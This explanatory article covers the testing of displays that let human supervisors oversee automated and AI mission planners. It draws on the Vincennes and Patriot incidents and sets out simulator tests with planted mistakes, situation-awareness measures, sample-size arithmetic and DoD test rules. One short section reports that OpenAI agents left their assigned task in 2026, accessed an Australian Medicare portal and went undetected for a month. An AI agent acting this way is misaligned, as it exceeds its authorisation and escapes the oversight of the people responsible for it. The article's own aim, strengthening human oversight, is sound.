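A Defense Science Board task force, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and published a summary in 2005. It found that identification of friendly aircraft had worked poorly and that Patriot crews lacked awareness of the surrounding airspace. Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The task force recommended involving operators more and giving them more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

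It also pointed out how rare enemy missiles had been. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at targets that Patriot defended. At a hypothetical error rate of one sortie in 1,000, a system that detected all nine missiles would also raise 41 false alarms, so only 9 of its 50 alerts (18%) would be true. A crew therefore needs a way to question an individual alert even when the system classifies nearly every aircraft correctly.

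Neither Aegis nor Patriot was a modern AI planner. Aegis did not propose the attack on Flight 655, and Patriot classified aircraft with rules that engineers had written in advance. Unlike them, a current planner may explain its recommendation in fluent sentences, but its supervisor may still have only a minute to decide, depend on one source of information and have little practice with false alarms. An explanation such as "classified as a missile because of its speed and direction" would not have saved the Tornado unless the Patriot crew had also had a reason to doubt the classification.

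### An agent case from 2026

The two military crews had minutes or less to find their mistakes, but the people responsible for software agents have sometimes learned of a departure much later. In June 2026, OpenAI agents that had left their assigned task accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least a month later. The dates alone don't show whether the company had no alert for this kind of departure or had one that went unread. In a 60-minute search, either failure would mean the supervisor found out long after she could do anything about it.

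### Comparing these records with the laboratory findings

The accidents support several laboratory findings. The Vincennes crew missed information on a display and misread events that did not match their expectations. Endsley and Jones describe both errors. The Patriot inquiries agree with experiments showing that people accept wrong advice when checking it is difficult, and they add that training can encourage this. The DASH results agree with Gegoff and colleagues' finding that recommendations speed up decisions.

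The inquiries can't show how much any one cause contributed. They started from a disaster and worked backwards, so they did not examine crews who had the same display and training but made no mistake. Estimating how much the hidden altitude trend mattered would require comparing similar crews with and without the trend displayed. Crowe's recommendation was sensible and would cost little compared with the harm, but a crew that expected an attack might have misread a trend arrow too.

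In the Vincennes case, the captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat, so a different judgement was possible with the information available that morning. The comparison is rough and doesn't show why the two captains differed, because the Sides had different equipment and was not in the same gun battle.

For Patriot, the missing figure is the number of times crews held fire after the system misclassified a friendly aircraft. If they held fire 100 times and fired twice, their checking was good but not good enough. If they never held fire, the human check added almost nothing, and other friendly aircraft survived because the system seldom misclassified them. The two shootdowns fit both cases equally well, but the cases call for different remedies.

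DASH compared work with and without the tools, but only on the outcomes it reported. A stronger design would separate the advice that corrected people from the advice that misled them. Kahn and colleagues could do this with their cadets partly because every aircraft had a known identity. Battle plans are harder to score because they seldom have one right answer. But a plan that sends an infrared weapon into cloud is wrong by any reasonable standard, so DASH's organisers could count how many people approved it.

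| Record | What it measured or found | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| DASH | Speed, number and validity of plans, with and without the tools | Share of bad plans that people rejected |
| Maven | Targets struck and staff needed | Share of wrong recommendations, and how many of them users caught |
| Vincennes | The crew's beliefs against the recorded altitude | Similar crews with the altitude trend on the main display |
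| Patriot | Causes of wrong classifications and of the decisions to fire | Cases in which crews overrode a wrong classification |

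## Testing the interface before it is used

The DASH results don't show how many bad plans people rejected. Testers can measure this in a simulator by planting mistakes, because they then know what the supervisor should have noticed and when.

### Planting departures and mistakes

The testers first list the departures that matter. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) describe a suitable method, goal-directed task analysis, in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*. Testers interview people who know the job, and work down from the supervisor's goals to her decisions and the information each decision needs. In the search, one decision is whether to reassign part of the search area from one aircraft to another. The list includes a headwind, which could change that decision, but not a detour of 50 m.

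The testers then write missions that contain these departures, along with mistakes by the planner and the monitor.

| Planted event | What the supervisor should do |
|---|---|
| A headwind makes aircraft 2 late, and an alert follows | Notice, and decide whether to move ground |
| Haze halves coverage while every aircraft stays on time | Notice that the search is going badly |
| A report places the boat outside all three areas | Question the whole plan |
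| The planner reassigns aircraft 2's waypoints | Notice that the plan has changed |
| Aircraft 2 is late, but the monitor stays silent | Notice without an alert |
| An alert reports a delay that hasn't happened | Check and dismiss it |
| The planner relies on a battery reading that is too low | Reject the recommendation |
| The planner makes a good recommendation that looks odd | Accept it |
| Nothing goes wrong | Leave the mission alone |

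When testers plant a mistake, they should include a clue to it on the display or in the messages. If nothing suggests that the battery gauge is faulty, a supervisor who accepts the recommendation has not overlooked anything. The testers should also give her other work, such as dealing with aircraft 4's faulty camera, and include enough uneventful missions that she doesn't expect trouble every time. If the planner uses a language model, they should record its recommendations and replay them for every participant, because the model might otherwise give each one different advice.

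An experiment can't measure over-reliance on an AI if the AI's recommendations are never wrong. In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh had 90 people in six groups decide whether to land a probe on Mars. When participants were shown information about weather, satellites and the probe's angle of entry, their first answers, given before they saw the AI's, matched it more often. Participants without this information more often changed their answers to match the AI's, which the researchers interpreted as over-reliance. But the AI was always right, so each of these changes corrected a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't separate agreement with the AI from good performance.

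The participants should resemble the people who will use the system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises assessing training on representative personnel, not on engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. An engineer who helped build the monitor may know that it often misses slow declines in coverage, and so watch for them.

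### Comparing four versions of the display

Testers can separate the effects of alerts and explanations by comparing four versions of the display: one with neither, one with alerts only, one with explanations only and one with both. All four show the same map, timeline and recommendations, and the testers assign participants to them at random. Comparing only the old display with the complete new one would not show which addition made the difference.

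The silent failures show what happens when supervisors come to depend on alerts. If d is the share of departures that the monitor catches, a the share the supervisor notices when an alert comes and s the share she notices when none comes, then:

share of departures noticed = da + (1 − d)s

Suppose a monitor detects 90% of departures, and supervisors who rely on its alerts notice 95% of the departures it detects but only 20% of those it misses. They then notice 87.5% of all departures. If supervisors without alerts notice 60%, the alerts are a large improvement overall, even though supervisors who rely on them notice few of the departures the monitor misses. To compare the two groups fairly on those missed departures, testers should plant the same departures in both, because the ones a monitor misses may be hard for anyone to see.

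Testers can also run the planner without a supervisor. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit wants a test system that compares people alone, AI alone and the two together. If the unsupervised planner completes more searches than the supervised one, the supervisor's changes may be doing harm, as some novices' interventions did in the study of exploring robots.

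### What each measure misses

| Measure | How to take it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of departures noticed | Count planted departures that the supervisor reports or acts on | Someone who reports trouble constantly will score well, so testers must also count false reports |
| Time to notice | Time from the first visible sign to her report | Departures she never notices have no time |
| Correct acceptance | Share of right recommendations that she accepts | Someone who accepts everything scores 100% |
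| Correct rejection | Share of wrong recommendations that she rejects | Someone who rejects everything scores 100%, and her own plan may be no better |
| Workload | A questionnaire such as NASA-TLX, or performance on a second task | A rating for the whole mission can hide a minute of overload |
| Situation awareness | Questions with known answers | She may understand the problem and still choose badly |

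Average time to notice is especially easy to misread. Suppose five of ten supervisors notice a delay with one display, taking 30 seconds on average, and nine of ten notice it with another, taking 50 seconds on average. The first display looks faster only because its average leaves out the five people who never noticed. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting the share of supervisors who noticed within a set time, such as two minutes.

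The Department of Defense recommends measuring workload in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. In the search, that means asking the supervisor about workload in the minutes after the headwind appears, and asking separately about the rest of the hour.

### Asking the supervisor what she knows

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests awareness by freezing a simulated mission at an unpredictable moment and hiding the displays. The supervisor then answers questions that cover the three levels of awareness. At minute 21 of the search, the questions might be "Which aircraft is late?", "Which area will have a gap if nothing changes?" and "Will aircraft 2 finish by minute 60?". The testers compare her answers with the simulation and calculate the percentage she got right.

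Freezing the mission to question the supervisor can measure her understanding at the busiest moment, but it interrupts the mission and relies on her memory. For example, she may not remember aircraft 2's battery level even if she could find it in two seconds.

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) tests the supervisor's awareness without pausing the mission. She receives a signal that a question is waiting, accepts the question when she has time and answers with the display in view. Testers measure how long she takes to answer correctly. The method gives her credit for knowing where to look, but the question adds to her work. It also tends to measure awareness in quiet moments, because she chooses when to answer.

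According to Green and colleagues, meta-analyses show that both methods are reliable and predict performance about equally well. With either method, a question about aircraft 2 may prompt the supervisor to look at it. The testers should therefore use separate missions, without questions, to measure how long the supervisor takes to notice a departure from the plan.

Freezing a live exercise to question the supervisor is usually impractical and may be dangerous. Green and colleagues suggest adding a short simulated mission to the exercise and asking the questions during that mission. They also propose scoring the reports that units already have to send on matters important to their commander. Testers could check how many required facts a supervisor reported, how many were correct and how long she took. Scoring these reports would keep the exercise realistic, but nobody has yet validated it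 as a measure of awareness.

Physiological measures might also avoid the interruption. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied two ways of recording brain activity during a complex task. Such a recording could replace questions in the search only if it distinguished a supervisor who knows that aircraft 2 is late from one who is merely alert.

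### Why trust and satisfaction ratings are not enough

A supervisor who missed a departure from the plan doesn't know she missed it, so she can't take it into account when she rates her own awareness. Green and colleagues report that the Situational Awareness Rating Technique, a popular self-rating scale, predicts mission performance only weakly, and that a meta-analysis found it did not predict scores on objective questions. Critics say it mostly measures workload. Another self-rating scale, designed for infantry missions, did not predict performance.

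A display can increase trust without clearly improving awareness, as one did in the squad-robot experiment by Boyce and colleagues. Buçinca and colleagues found that people may even prefer a design when they catch fewer mistakes with it.

Ratings can still show that a supervisor finds the alerts irritating and may switch them off, and her comments can show which part of the screen confuses her. Testers can also compare her trust in the system with its reliability. If she trusts its wind forecasts and battery readings equally, but the battery readings are wrong far more often, she needs better information about the batteries.

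### A higher score with more wrong plans approved

Suppose a test produces these invented results for 1,000 recommendations with each display, of which 800 are right and 200 are wrong.

| Result | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 600 of 800 (75%) | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Correct decisions overall | 720 of 1,000 (72%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
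| Wrong plans approved | 80 | 120 |

Overall accuracy rises by eight percentage points, but supervisors approve 50% more wrong plans. Reporting only the accuracy gain would make the explanations look like a clear success.

The overall figure also depends on how many wrong recommendations the testers planted. If half had been wrong, the same acceptance and rejection rates would have given 67.5% without explanations and 65% with them, and the explanations would have looked harmful. Reporting the two rates separately lets readers calculate the overall figure for the planner's real error rate.

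With separate rates, the designers can also weigh the harm of each kind of error. With explanations, supervisors wrongly reject 120 fewer good plans and wrongly approve 40 more bad ones. The explanations are worthwhile in this test only if approving a bad plan is less than three times as harmful as rejecting a good one.

### How many participants the test needs

Suppose supervisors notice 60% of departures with one display and 80% with another. The number of participants needed in each group to detect this difference is:

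n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates and p̄ is their average. The value 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. The value 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The result is 81.2, so the test needs 82 independent participants per group, each facing one planted departure. Distinguishing a detection rate of 70% from one of 80% would require about 290 participants per group.

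With four versions of the display, 41 people per version are enough to test the overall effect of alerts, because 82 people have alerts and 82 don't. The same 164 people can test the overall effect of explanations. Testing whether explanations help more when there are also alerts would take roughly four times as many people, if the difference in how much they help were also 20 points.

Few organisations can spare 164 trained supervisors, so testers usually give each participant several departures. One person's results tend to resemble one another, so ten departures per person are not worth ten people. If m is the number of departures per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results, then:

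participants needed = n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

If each participant encounters ten departures and the correlation is 0.3, the test needs 31 people per group. But participants who have already had nine departures will be watching for the tenth.

Small tests can find faults in a display, but they can't show that two displays are equally good. Boyce and colleagues had about 15 people per group, so a difference in awareness between two displays had to be just over one standard deviation, a very large effect, before they had an 80% chance of detecting it.

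A perfect result can also be misleading. If supervisors miss no departures in n independent trials, the highest true miss rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If supervisors notice every departure in 30 trials, the true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 trials without a miss, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. Testers can run the monitoring software through thousands of simulated missions to measure its own misses, but they need people to find out whether anyone notices its alerts.

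### What to decide before the test

The testers should write down the pass marks before they see any results, or they may be tempted to accept whatever the display achieves. For the search, they might choose the following pass marks.

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Misses by the monitor | Below 1% for a report that the boat is elsewhere, and below 5% for a serious delay |
| Misses by the supervisor | Below 10% within two minutes of an alert |
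| False alarms | No more than one every two hours in missions where nothing goes wrong |
| Wrong plans approved | No higher a share than with the current display |
| Conditions | Four aircraft, headwinds up to 20 knots, haze, radio gaps of up to two minutes and one other task |

These values are illustrations, not recommendations. A more harmful departure needs a lower limit. The result applies only to the conditions tested. Testers should count false alarms per hour in missions with no departures. They should not rely on the share of alerts that are true, because planted departures make that share higher than it would be in real use.

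Testers need to set the number of trials before they start. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%, they could run 29 trials and allow no misses, or run 46 and allow one. They can't run 29, see a miss and then add 17 more, because the extra chance to pass would weaken the test. The 29-trial test will also often fail a good display. A display with a true miss rate of 5%, well within the limit, has only a 23% chance of passing.

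### Retesting after an update

A planner update that reduces errors can still lead a supervisor to approve more wrong plans if the remaining errors are of a kind she hasn't learned to catch. Suppose an old planner makes 50 wrong recommendations in 1,000, mostly because it misjudges headwinds. The supervisor has learned to check the wind, so she rejects 40 of them and approves ten. An update cuts the wrong recommendations to 30 in 1,000, but most now come from battery readings. She rejects only six and approves 24.

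A full test after every update would be too slow, so testers can start by running the new planner through the stored missions without participants. This remeasures the monitor's misses and false alarms and shows where the recommendations have changed. If the planner makes new kinds of mistakes or its explanations change, a group of supervisors should repeat the affected missions. Testers should repeat the full test when there is a new display, a new type of mission or a change in the supervisor's responsibilities.

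Some events in service should also trigger a retest, including a serious departure that nobody noticed until after the mission, false alarms above the agreed limit, and a sudden change in how often supervisors reject recommendations. A fall in rejections could mean either that the planner has improved or that supervisors have stopped checking its recommendations.

### Current US test guidance

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the main US rules for testing military AI under realistic conditions. Testers must evaluate whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, and recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Programme managers must set criteria that trigger further testing after the system enters service. The manual took effect in December 2024, and the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still showed it unchanged in July 2026.

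The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, so it leaves out planners that use language models and many that follow learned policies. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook also leaves the particular problems of testing generative AI for a later edition. It treats systems whose only AI follows human-written rules as ordinary software, which would include many planners that search for a plan. The procedure described here suits all of these planners because it tests how supervisors respond to the planner's output.

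There may be little time for such tests. According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release and lets a board waive test requirements not set by law. A team could rerun stored missions in 30 days but could hardly recruit and test 164 supervisors.

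Monitoring in service is also uncertain. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that three of the ten officials surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Without monitoring, nobody would have the counts of false alarms and rejected recommendations that should trigger a retest.
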